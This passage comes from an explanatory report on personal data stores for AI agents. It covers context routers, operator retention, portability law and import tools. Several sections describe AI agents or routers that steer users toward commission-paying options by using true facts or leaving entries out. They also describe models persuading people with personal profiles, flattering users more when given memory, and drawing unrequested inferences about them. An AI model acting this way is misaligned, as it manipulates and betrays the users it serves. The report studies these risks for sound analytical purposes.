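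| The profile and the most detailed categories | 4.20 |
| The profile and the full browsing history | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues report that the categories preserved 97.2% of the full history's performance. That figure overstates the result a little, since an agent that knew nothing about the user would get 53% on the same measure. The gain over the basic profile is a better measure. The full history raised the score by 1.02 points and the categories by 0.90, or 88% as much, which is still a good result for far less revealing data. But the model that wrote the plans also judged them, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of eight human raters.

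The privacy result is weaker. A fixed list prevents some leaks, because a model that can only choose from listed categories can't accidentally include the name of a clinic. But the profile that accompanied the categories contained the character's name, address and date of birth. To choose the categories, the team also sent the full histories to GPT-5 nano, a model in OpenAI's cloud, because many models that run on a user's own device couldn't handle that much text. The team designed a token-based permission system but didn't build it.

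Travel planning is also an easy case for coarse data. A category such as "business travel" might help an agent suggest a city, but the agent can't work out from it which nights to book.

### Where the user's control ends

According to the workshop report, a store's trustworthiness should depend on enforceable and auditable operations rather than on voluntary compliance by the services that receive the data. A store can meet that standard only until it releases an entry. When the model reads that the traveller will pay $250, the operator has the figure too and can save it or pass it on.

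Operators limit how long they keep user data, but rarely to the length of one task. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation for 30 AI products in October. Even in their temporary chat modes, Perplexity kept chats for 24 hours, Gemini for 72 hours and Claude for 30 days. Only six of the 30 products let users opt out of having people review their data. The researchers didn't test whether the controls worked as documented.

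Revoking access therefore affects only future requests. If the traveller cancels the agent's token the day after the booking, the agent can't request more data, but the venue, the dates and the price limit remain wherever the operator has saved them. If the operator has already used them to train a model, deleting the saved copy won't undo the training.

The operator also sees what the user types. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), the host application keeps the full conversation and each connected server gets only the part it needs, so a calendar service cannot read a conversation about the user's health. But the host is usually the operator's own app, so this rule does not protect the user from the operator.

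An operator can use the conversation to infer information that the store has withheld. Kochar and colleagues built a small search assistant and gave it eight ordinary queries, including one about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug. The assistant used these to build a profile covering the person's health, money, housing, mental health and job. When the user opted out, the assistant stopped saving the inferences but still made them. In another demonstration, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. The publishers that honoured the user's privacy setting stopped keeping records, but the AI provider's log barely changed.

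The same could happen in the hotel search. The store withheld how much the traveller had saved, but a limit of $250 a night hints at wealth. Wu and colleagues found that models favoured sponsors more when users merely seemed well off. The traveller can't correct such a guess in the store, because the store doesn't contain it. The O'Reilly essay leaves agents' private inferences outside the user's repository.

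### The router needs to be loyal too

The context router reads the user's entries and decides what others learn, so it is itself an agent. Its mistakes can undo the benefits of the rest of the design.

Current models tend to release too much. Zhang and colleagues gave three people and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly 4,000 pairs of a stored fact and a request, and asked whether the fact should affect the answer. Each person marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. At those rates, a model would release 20 to 30 entries from a store of 50, while a person would release about ten. The three people were judging for strangers, though, and the actual users might have chosen differently. A router may also be less careful because it sends data mostly to other agents, and *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that language models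 leak more personal data to agents than to humans.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to select facts more carefully. The share of its selections that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%, but the share of relevant facts that it found fell from 94% to 67%. A router like this would reveal less about the traveller but might fail to mention the quiet room. Such omissions may not matter much in ordinary chat, because even when models received only facts that people considered relevant, people rated 55% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

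Those are failures of competence, but a router can also be disloyal. Suppose the router comes from a company that earns hotel commissions, and the traveller's store contains the entry "had a bad stay at the Grand Hotel". If the router leaves that entry out, even a loyal agent may book the Grand. The workshop report recommends running the memory manager on the user's device or in another environment the user controls, which would remove one outside company from this step.

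### What encryption, contracts and logs can do

Encryption protects the store from thieves, and from the company that hosts it if only the user has the keys. It does little about the gaps described above, because an ordinary model needs readable text. The main ways to protect that text are to run the model on the user's machine or in a private cloud whose software outsiders can verify, which a later section covers. Contracts and audit logs help more directly with the gaps.

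| Gap | What a contract can do | What the store's log can do |
|---|---|---|
| The operator copies released entries | Forbid keeping or reusing them | Show what the operator received, but not what it did next |
| Revocation doesn't recall old data | Require deletion | Show what the user should ask the operator to delete |
| The operator draws its own inferences | Forbid profiling | Nothing, because the conversation doesn't pass through the store |
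| The router releases too much or too little | Make the router's supplier responsible | Reveal unnecessary releases, and omissions if it also lists what the router held back |

Software could attach some of these terms to the data. *Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents* (Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) proposes machine-readable policies that state how and under what conditions an agent may use each piece of personal data. But Kochar and colleagues found that neither MCP nor Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, has a field for privacy preferences, so they had to put theirs in a general-purpose field that a recipient could ignore.

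The history of web browsers suggests that such terms need legal force. Do Not Track, a browser signal that asked websites not to follow users, relied on voluntary compliance and failed. Californian law backs its successor, Global Privacy Control, and attorneys general in three states have taken enforcement action over it. Kochar and colleagues say compliance is improving steadily but slowly. Enforcement is harder when nobody outside the company can see a breach, and users of a cloud-based agent have to trust that the company has deleted their data.

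An audit log is most useful against a bad router, because the router makes its choices inside the store. If the log shows that a hotel search used a bank statement, the traveller can block access to financial entries before the next trip.

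## Does control over memory protect users from manipulation?

If the router works as intended and the traveller can read, correct and delete every entry in the store, the traveller should be harder for an agent to manipulate. That is much of the appeal of Schneier's proposal and others like it. This reasoning depends on the assumptions that users know what the agent remembers, that they act on what they know, and that nobody can use a correct memory to harm them. Keeping the data with users helps most with knowing what the agent remembers, and much less with stopping the agent from using true facts against them.

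### What ChatGPT remembers

Most of what ChatGPT has remembered about people is information they never asked it to keep. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT data and donated it for research. Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a request to remember something, and ChatGPT saved the rest by itself. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same split among 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. Both teams identified requests by searching users' messages for phrases such as "remember this", so they would have missed requests worded in other ways, but probably too few to change the result.

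Dash and colleagues estimate that 28% of the memories contained personal data as EU law defines it, and that 7% contained data from the law's most sensitive categories, most often about health. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human labellers only 74% of the time. Psychological content, mostly about what the user wanted, appeared in 52% of the memories, and GPT-4o agreed with human labellers about it 93% of the time. Some memories would be useful to anyone who wanted to sell the user something. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another recorded that the user relied on ChatGPT for advice because they had little money and couldn't easily see their doctors.

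Most of the memories were also accurate. Dash and colleagues report that 84% were grounded in what users had said, but they measured this by how many of a memory's words appear somewhere in the user's history, and common words often appear there by chance. A better test used GPT-4o to compare each memory with the user's conversations. It classified 77% of the memories as things users had said in the same or similar words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. In one of the weaker cases, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

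Zaman and Hoque found another kind of mistake, in which ChatGPT recorded a passing symptom as a lasting condition. Their estimate that 41% of memories contained health information is probably too high, since the same classifier gave 82% of them a score meant for text with no personal health data. A user who reviewed all these memories would find some errors to fix, but most entries would be true.

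Such a review is now harder for ChatGPT users. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of memories with a summary as the default view, though users could switch back. Exported data no longer seemed to include individual memories. When the researchers tried the older system, the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear when ChatGPT saved something. A personal store that waits for the user to accept each proposed memory would solve both problems.

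But a list of entries can't show everything a model could conclude from them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history. For example, it might infer from a request to edit a sick-leave note that the user feels pressure to work while ill. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77% accurate. One participant had looked through their own chat logs before without noticing many of these patterns. ChatGPT may not draw the same conclusions as the researchers' tool, but a traveller reading through a personal store would also find it hard to see what a model could infer from it.

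### Do people correct what they find?

No one seems to have published how often people open, edit or delete an AI system's memories. The number of memories isn't yet much of an obstacle to checking them. People who had any memories averaged about 32 in Dash and colleagues' sample and about nine in Zaman and Hoque's, which would take a few minutes to check. An agent that reads its user's mail and calendar would soon accumulate far more.

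*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence of how often people withhold data when given the choice. The researchers gave 38 students a chatbot to use for two weeks and let them delete any exchange they wanted to keep out of the study. Six students deleted a total of 14 queries out of roughly 3,400. Some of the others may have avoided sensitive subjects because they knew researchers were collecting their chats.

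People who don't edit what an AI system remembers about them may still be unhappy with what it keeps. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI system to forget something. The incidents fell into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences that the usual lists of sensitive data leave out. Existing controls handle such cases poorly. Turning memory off also loses the useful entries, deleting entries one by one requires finding them first, and a temporary chat helps only people who think of it before they start.

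Xu and colleagues built an alternative called Fence. The user chooses categories once, and the software keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen participants found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. A personal store could work the same way, but excluding whole conversations could also leave out useful details. If the traveller mentioned a sleep medication while planning a trip, the store might not save their preference for a quiet room.

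People who restrict access to their data may still leave it open to the operator. Monteiro and colleagues asked their participants how comfortable they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, with different uses of each inference. The average was 3.8 for the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.6 for advertisers using it to choose ads, and 2.3 for outside tools using it to take actions. Even the nine participants with high privacy concern averaged 3.6 for the AI company. The group was small and had a lot of AI experience, and the question didn't mention steering. But if other users feel the same way, they will block advertisers and leave the operator with the access it would need to steer them.

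### How true facts help a persuader

Now suppose the traveller has checked every entry and all of them are correct. One entry records that they want a quiet room. An agent whose operator earns a commission on the $205 hotel could point out that its rooms face a courtyard and remind the traveller how badly they slept on their last trip. Both statements could be true even if the $180 hotel is just as quiet.

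Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, measured how much this kind of tailoring matters. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies, identified only by letters, as long-term investments. Each participant then spent up to ten minutes discussing the ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for an order that the researchers had chosen without regard to the participant's view. The participants then ranked the companies again. For half of the participants, the researchers gave the model a profile that included their age, occupation, income, household, location and values, and told it to tie every reply to some fact about their life. The researchers kept the evidence and the sequence of arguments the same for everyone.

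When the model had the profile, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. They also moved further towards the model's order. But they rated the model about the same with or without the profile on response quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, two kinds of trust and whether they would use it again. They noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but noticing it didn't protect them.

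This comes close to testing whether a correct memory protects people. The participants had filled in the profile themselves, so they knew what was in it, and it was presumably correct. But unlike the owner of a personal store, they couldn't withdraw any of it, and nobody had told them the model would use it in its arguments.

The experiment measured influence rather than harm. The researchers picked companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, and nobody had money at stake. The effect was also narrower than the main result suggests, because tailoring changed how participants ranked the companies but not how likely they said they were to invest. On that second measure, the model's first choice gained 27.6 points on its last choice with the profile and 27.4 without it. Earlier research is mixed too. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which tailored political messages did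 no better than generic ones, and larger studies in which a model's training and prompting mattered more than personalisation.

Accurate memory can help a persuader as well as a loyal agent, because both need to predict how the user will react. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, wrote profiles of 14 historical figures using half of each person's autobiography, then had a model predict their reactions to events in the other half. A profile of about 5,000 words gave most of the benefit of the original text, which was about 25 times as long. Gulaya was testing his own system, with AI models as judges, but the result suggests that a short profile is enough to help either a persuader or a loyal agent.

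Here are some invented entries that could work both ways:

| True entry | How a loyal agent might use it | How a disloyal agent might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a quiet room | Rule out rooms above a bar | Praise the quiet of the hotel that pays a commission |
| Gives a talk at nine on the first morning | Look for hotels within walking distance | Warn against taking a chance on a cheaper hotel |
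| Worries about failing at work | Leave time to prepare | Present a room upgrade as an investment in the talk |

The traveller could withhold the entry about failing at work, and the booking would be little affected. The other two entries are harder to withhold because the agent needs them to choose well.

Withholding information also doesn't stop models from persuading many users. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 27% of the people who received no personalisation still changed their ranking. The model knew only their first ranking, their reasons for it and how likely they were to invest. The traveller's request may also reveal what the store withholds. Models can favour a sponsor even when they know nothing about the user. Withholding a fact works best against a service that has never had it, such as a new agent or an advertiser.

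### Memory and sycophancy

Memory can also harm users when nobody is trying to persuade them. One risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a plausible mistake about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. For questions that the model answered correctly without any history, the researchers counted how often it switched to the answer that fitted the user's mistake.

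| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

All five models in the study became more sycophantic when given memory. Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the memory systems keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's corrections.

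User corrections helped a great deal. When the simulated user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate for Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. Memory also improved answers when the user's belief was right. In those cases, the notes led the model to correct 72% to 87% of its wrong answers on moral questions.

This is good evidence that correcting a memory can protect people, but only if they realise their belief is wrong. Suppose an entry records that the traveller believes antibiotics cure flu. The entry is accurate about what they think, so they would have no reason to change it when checking for errors. Bensal and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a user edits the notes later.

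Jain and colleagues found a similar effect with real users. They made a memory profile from two weeks of each student's chats and asked five models for advice about personal disputes, with and without the profile. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. The researchers also asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations reflected a student's views more strongly only when the model had inferred those views correctly. So a user who corrects an agent's mistaken idea of their politics might get more one-sided answers.

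Moving the memory to the user wouldn't change this, because the model would read the same text. Entries users write about themselves may even make it worse. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for problems caused by long-term memory, includes cases where a model defers to a user's claimed expertise even though the user's earlier opinion is clearly wrong. A traveller who writes "I'm an expert at finding good hotels" might get less useful advice.

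### Written preferences instead of profiles

In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that people should tell an assistant how to serve them, rather than have it rely on a description of them. Users would do this through what the paper calls a user-controlled intent layer, which would include some stable facts about the person, but also current goals, temporary exclusions, acceptable trade-offs and limits on what the assistant may do. For example, a user might ask for a quiet hotel near a venue, or for recommendations without overt commercial pressure.

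Instructions have an advantage over descriptions such as "worries about failing at work", which a persuader can use. A traveller who tells an agent to "book the cheapest quiet room within ten minutes' walk" can check its work. If the agent books the $205 hotel when the $180 one meets the rule, anyone who sees both options can tell that something went wrong. Explicit instructions can also change what models do, as the request for a neutral table did in the flight experiments.

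Liu and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their proposal. A readable profile that covers many parts of someone's life could be more invasive than the scattered profiles that companies hold now, and the intent layer wouldn't replace those profiles. When people's wishes conflict, the assistant has to decide whether to follow what they want today or what they said they wanted last month. If it offers only one or two options, users may mistake a paid placement for advice. Nobody can write a rule for every purchase, so the assistant would still have to guess at some preferences.

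The stock-ranking experiment doesn't show whether written preferences would help, because its profiles described the participants but didn't include their wishes about how the model should use the information. A rule such as "don't use my circumstances to argue for an option" might have reduced the effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest other safeguards, such as showing an unpersonalised version of the advice next to the personalised one, and telling users which outcome the agent is promoting and whose goal that outcome serves.

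### How to compare user-held and operator-held memory

None of these studies compared memory that the user holds with memory that the operator holds. A good experiment would give everyone the same model and the same starting facts, then randomly assign each person to one of four arrangements:

- The agent has no memory.
- The operator holds the memory and hides it.
- The operator holds the memory and lets the user see and edit it.
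- The user holds the memory in a personal store.

If people did equally well with editable memory whether or not the operator held it, the benefit would come from seeing and editing the entries, and storing them outside the operator's control would add nothing. The operator would have a stake in the outcome for half of the participants in each group.

Researchers should mainly measure what people decide, since satisfaction ratings would have missed the effect that Rahman and colleagues found. Participants should state their criteria and first choice before they hear from the agent. Researchers could then calculate how much each person lost by following its advice, which would be $25 in the hotel example. The agent should give good advice in some trials, because otherwise a store that led people to ignore all advice would look like a success.

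The researchers would also need to record which entries people opened, edited or restricted, and everything the model received. If the store failed to protect someone, these records would help show whether that person hadn't used the controls or had revealed the same facts in conversation. Some participants should start with mistaken beliefs, to test whether editing memory reduces sycophancy.

A study like this would have to be fairly large. Suppose that letting users hold the memory halved the effect of tailoring, so that 47% of them changed their minds instead of 59%. By a standard calculation, the study would need about 270 people in each of its two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also run for at least several weeks, because people who check every entry on the first day may stop by the end of the month.

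## Does portable memory make providers treat users better?

Users with portable memory can leave an agent they suspect of steering them, without having to prove it. An operator that expects this has a reason to treat them well. *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* (Riley, 2025) argues that when people can move freely, they choose services that meet their needs, which gives companies a reason to build such services. Riley heads the Data Transfer Initiative, which builds tools for moving personal data between services. Governments make a similar argument. According to the OECD's *Mapping data portability initiatives, opportunities and challenges*, portability can increase competition by reducing switching costs and lock-in.

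A personal data store would make leaving easiest, because the traveller could cancel one agent's access and give another access to the same entries. Operators still hold most people's agent memories, so those people have to export them before they can move them to another agent.

### How memory makes it hard to leave

After a year, the agent's memory includes the traveller's preference for a quiet room, which airline lost their luggage and how early they like to arrive. A new agent would have to build up this record again and would make mistakes in the meantime. Suppose the traveller values the time and trouble of this at $150. If steering costs them $25 a booking and they make four bookings a year, they would need 18 months with a perfectly loyal agent to recover the cost of switching, so many people would stay with their current agent.

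Moure and colleagues describe how switching assistants becomes harder over time. Each conversation or uploaded file makes an assistant more useful, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Companies also make switching harder by bundling, as Google does by building Gemini into its office software. Moure and colleagues expect companies to win users by working better than their rivals and then, once growth slows, to start tuning their models to serve the companies' own interests.

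In August 2025, Riley saw no significant lock-in yet, though he expected personalisation to create it. Agents such as Muse and Dots have since made switching harder, because users who leave one must also reconnect their accounts and explain their regular tasks again.

### When steering pays

A simple condition shows how much easier exit could help. Let *c* be what the operator gains by steering a user once, *d* the chance that the user detects it, *q* the chance that a user who detects it leaves, and *V* the future profit the operator would lose. Steering pays when

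*c* > *d* × *q* × *V*

In the hotel example, *c* is the $12 commission. Suppose the operator makes a profit of $10 a month from the traveller and would otherwise keep them for five years, so *V* is $600. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Chance of detection (*d*) | Chance of leaving (*q*) | Future profit (*V*) | Expected loss | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | $600 | $1.20 | Yes |
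| 2% | 50% | $600 | $6 | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | $600 | $6 | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | $600 | $30 | No |
| 10% | 50% | $200 | $10 | Yes |

Portability mainly raises *q*. If users detect steering 2% of the time, raising *q* from 10% to 50% increases the operator's expected loss from $1.20 to $6, which is still less than the commission. Even if every user who noticed left, the loss would only equal the commission. If users detect steering 10% of the time, the same rise in *q* increases the loss from $6 to $30, and steering is no longer profitable. Easier exit therefore works well only when users have a reasonable chance of noticing steering.

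The last row accounts for a side effect of portability. People who can leave easily can also switch to a cheaper service, so operators may have to cut their prices. If competition reduces *V* to $200, the expected loss falls to $10 and steering becomes profitable again. The traveller is still somewhat better off than under lock-in, where the expected loss was only $6 and a commission of $8 would have been enough to make steering profitable.

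In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler modeled why a company would keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, it does so if customers pay enough above cost that losing their future business would outweigh the gain from cheating. A company forced by competition to sell at cost would have no future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler argued that competition doesn't have to push prices that low, because companies can also compete by spending on their brands, and they then need the higher price to recover that spending.

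The model assumes that when a company cheats one customer, every customer finds out and stops buying. In the hotel example, if the user were certain to detect the cheating and leave, *V* would have to exceed $12 to keep the operator honest. With a 2% chance of detection and a 50% chance that the user then leaves, it would have to exceed $1,200.

The condition leaves out publicity. If a journalist showed that an operator was steering its users, many people who had never noticed a bad booking might leave, and quickly. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes people choosing AI services for their values rather than their performance, sometimes in sudden reaction to the news. Steering everyone is therefore riskier for an operator than the table suggests, and portability increases that risk by letting many people leave at once. But if rival services take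 commissions too, users have little reason to leave.

### What users can move between assistants

Several companies now help people import their memories from a competitor's assistant. Anthropic opened its import tool to free users in March 2026, which MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) describes as an attempt to win customers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The tool is a prompt, as Willison (2026) observed. The user copies it from Claude into the old assistant, and it asks for a list of every memory the assistant has stored and anything else it has learned about them. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries.

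Google introduced a similar tool later that month (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*) and was still promoting it in November (Google, 2026, *ICYMI*). Gemini also accepts a user's full chat history as a compressed file of up to 5 GB, and the user can then continue the old conversations in Gemini (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). Meta also lets people import chat files, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

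Moving data out of ChatGPT is easier than moving it in. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT had no comparable import tool. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* describes a more limited method, in which the user uploads an exported file to a new conversation, where ChatGPT can refer to it. This doesn't transfer memories or custom instructions, even between one person's accounts.

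People who want to leave ChatGPT can download their chats in JSON, a format that other software can read. The export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. People with Business or Enterprise accounts can't export their data through the settings.

What users lose depends on the kind of information:

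| What the old assistant has | How the user can move it | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Past chats | As a file, to Gemini or Meta AI | The ability to continue them in Claude or ChatGPT |
| Facts and instructions from the user | As pasted text | Anything the old assistant fails to list or the new one fails to save |
| Conclusions the old assistant has saved | As pasted text, if the assistant lists them | The evidence behind them |
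| Conclusions it draws afresh for each answer | No direct way | All of them, unless the new assistant draws the same ones |
| Access to mail, calendars and payment | No direct way | All of it, until the user connects the accounts again |

The old operator's model writes the list of memories, even though that operator would rather keep the customer. There's no evidence that any company has deliberately shortened these lists, but users would find it hard to tell if one had. Anthropic's request ends by asking the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, and the user has to trust the answer. Users can't reliably check the list against ChatGPT's visible memory summary, which may omit details, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

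The new assistant can lose information as well. In their requests to the old assistant, Google asks it to "sum up" what it knows, 9to5Google reported, while Anthropic asks it to preserve the user's own words and not summarise. But Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that imports are experimental and that Claude, which focuses on work, may not keep personal details unrelated to it. Claude might keep a traveller's projects but lose their preference for a quiet room.

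These losses may matter less than they seem. Gulaya's results with short profiles suggest that a good list of memories could be nearly as useful as years of chats. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew mostly accurate conclusions from people's ChatGPT histories, so a new assistant with the full history could probably work out much of what the old one had inferred. But neither study tested a real move between assistants.

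Agents are harder to move than chatbots. Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) calls progress so far "inconsistent and very incomplete". Developers know where an assistant keeps its chat histories and can design a common format for them, but an agent's information about its user may be spread across its memory, its working files and the rules about what it may do. Meta's export covers the Meta AI app and website, the Vibes app and Meta's AI glasses, but the list of products it covers doesn't mention Muse.

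Switching providers also gives a second company the user's data, and the first keeps its copy until the user deletes it. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. Someone who leaves one operator because it steered them may therefore give the next one the data it needs to do the same. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory to reduce this risk. It searches an exported ChatGPT or Claude file for conversations about subjects such as health and money, then lets the user remove or redact them before importing the rest elsewhere. The tool runs on the user's own device, but users must install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time.

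### The legal right to take data elsewhere

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the EU a right to data portability since 2018. They can get the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send the data directly to the second if this is technically feasible. The right covers automated processing based on the person's consent or a contract with them, which probably includes most of what a personal agent does.

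The word "provided" limits what people can take. Moure and colleagues explain that it covers what users supply and what a service observes them doing, but usually not what the service infers. The traveller could take their request for a quiet room and a record of the hotels they viewed, but perhaps not the agent's conclusion that they prefer expensive hotels. Article 15 gives people a separate right of access to such conclusions, but not necessarily in a format another agent could use. California also requires companies to disclose inferences on request.

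Article 20 of the GDPR doesn't oblige any company to accept the data. Companies offer import tools because they want each other's customers. When Google launched its tool for importing chats into Gemini, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so most of the people with a GDPR right to take their chats out of ChatGPT couldn't use it.

Researchers tested how well companies complied in the law's first years. For *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (2019), Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson made 230 real portability requests. The companies sent back files in many formats, some of which didn't meet the law's requirements, and some companies confused portability with other rights. *Data Portability Between Online Services* (2021), by Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues, examined 182 online services, including the 100 most visited websites in the EU, and concluded that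 the promise of easy transfers was far from fulfilled.

Syrmoudis and colleagues also found that the most popular services exported more data, and offered more ways to import it, than less popular ones did. This is surprising, because the largest companies have the most customers to lose. They think exports posed little threat because direct transfers barely existed. ChatGPT fits half of this pattern, since it lets people download their chats but has no tool for importing chats from a rival. Direct transfers were still rare in March 2026, according to the Data Transfer Initiative, which doubts that technical difficulty is a good excuse.

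*Data Portability Revisited*, co-written by a co-founder of a personal data company, argues that European law still mainly serves the companies that hold the data. It proposes that people instead gather their data in a secure space of their own, where services would come to use it. This would remove the week-long wait for an export and the need to trust the old assistant's account of what it knows, but it wouldn't capture conclusions that the operator never puts in the store.

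### Proposals to make memory portable

Moure and colleagues think companies have every reason to hoard memory and no compelling reason to share it, so their proposals aim to change those incentives. They recommend a common standard for memory servers. A user could then choose one server as a hub that each assistant reads from and writes to, or each assistant could keep its own memory and synchronise it with the user's chosen copy. A user could also keep sensitive memories on their own machine and share the rest.

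If companies refuse to cooperate, Moure and colleagues would legally require major AI companies to release memory free of charge to accredited developers whom the user has authorised. This duty would go further than Article 20 usually does, because it would cover inferences that materially shape the user's experience. They also suggest that competition authorities consider whether a company that forces users to keep their memory with it is illegally tying products, which means making customers take a second product to get the first. Riley's principles likewise cover personal data that an AI service uses to customise its behaviour, but not its training data or the model itself.

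Moure and colleagues cite banking as a precedent. EU law requires banks to give licensed companies free access to customers' account data and payment functions, while a voluntary American standard supports 114 million customer connections. These systems are good evidence that sensitive data can move securely on a large scale. But as Moure and colleagues acknowledge, bank records are far more uniform than an agent's notes about a person. We also can't tell from the number of connections whether banks treat their customers better.

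Common formats are at an early stage. The Data Transfer Initiative has published a specification for exported conversations, which it describes in *AI & Data Portability*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Portable Memory* sets out a research programme on memory that people could use with many AI systems.

Open standards may also leave the largest companies dominant. Moure and colleagues point out that email and the web run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate email and browsers by offering better products that worked well together. They add that MCP may be strengthening the leading chatbots by connecting them to more tools. A popular operator might keep most of its users even if they could take their memories elsewhere.

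### Evidence from portable phone numbers

No one seems to have published data on whether import tools make people switch AI assistants more often, or whether companies treat users better as a result. The closest evidence comes from phone companies, which had to let customers keep their numbers when switching carriers.

American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when switching carriers in May 1993. V. Brian Viard's *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) compared AT&T contracts that included toll-free service with similar contracts that didn't. As the date approached, AT&T reduced its profit margins on the contracts with toll-free service relative to the others. American mobile phone customers gained the same right in November 2003. Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) found that prices fell by about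 1% for the plans with the fewest minutes and nearly 7% for those with the most.

The speed of switching also seems to matter. Sean Lyons compared countries in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (2006) and found that portability reduced average prices and increased switching where transferring a number took five days or less, but not where it took longer. If the same were true of AI assistants, a seven-day wait for a chat history could remove much of the benefit, although a user can copy a list of memories in minutes.

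These studies are good evidence that easier exit makes companies compete on price, but weaker evidence that it would prevent steering. A phone customer can read the price on the bill, while a traveller never sees the $180 room that the agent left out. A phone number also moves to a new provider intact, unlike an agent's knowledge of its user. And a company that cuts prices to keep its customers earns less from each one, which is how *V* fell to $200 in the hotel example.

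Portable memory could improve detection a little if people used it to consult two agents instead of switching between them. The traveller could give both the same notes and ask each for a hotel. If the first suggests the $205 room and the second finds an equally good one for $180, the traveller saves $25 without knowing why the first agent missed it. They couldn't conclude that the first agent was steering them, since chatbots often give different recommendations for innocent reasons. But if it repeatedly missed cheaper rooms that were just as good, they would have a good reason to leave.

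## What happened when people were offered personal data stores?

A personal data store would be the easiest way for a traveller to have two agents work from the same notes. Start-ups, universities, large technology companies and the Flemish government have offered such stores since about 2007, but none has become a common place to keep personal data. An agent might remove some of the obstacles these projects met, but others would remain.

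### Stores from before AI agents

Google had the best chance of reaching a mass audience. In 2008 it opened Google Health, a free service where people could collect their medical records from hospitals and pharmacies, add their own notes and share the result. In 2011 it announced that the service would close at the start of 2012. Google said that some technically minded patients, carers and fitness enthusiasts had used the service, but that the company hadn't found a way to make it part of daily life for millions of people. Microsoft ran a similar store, HealthVault, from 2007 to 2019.

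Mydex, a British company founded in 2007, tried to avoid the conflicts of interest that come with ordinary investors. It is a community interest company, so the law limits how much profit it can pay out. People get their store free, and the organisations that connect to it pay. In 2012 the UK government chose Mydex as one of the first companies to check people's identities online, for what became GOV.UK Verify. This might have given millions of people a reason to open a store, but Mydex was not one of the providers when the service fully launched in 2016.

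The Hub of All Things began in 2013 as a £1.2 million research project at six British universities, led by Irene Ng of the University of Warwick. It gave each person a small database and legal rights over its contents, so that they could license their data to apps. A spin-off company, later called Dataswift, sold the technology to businesses.

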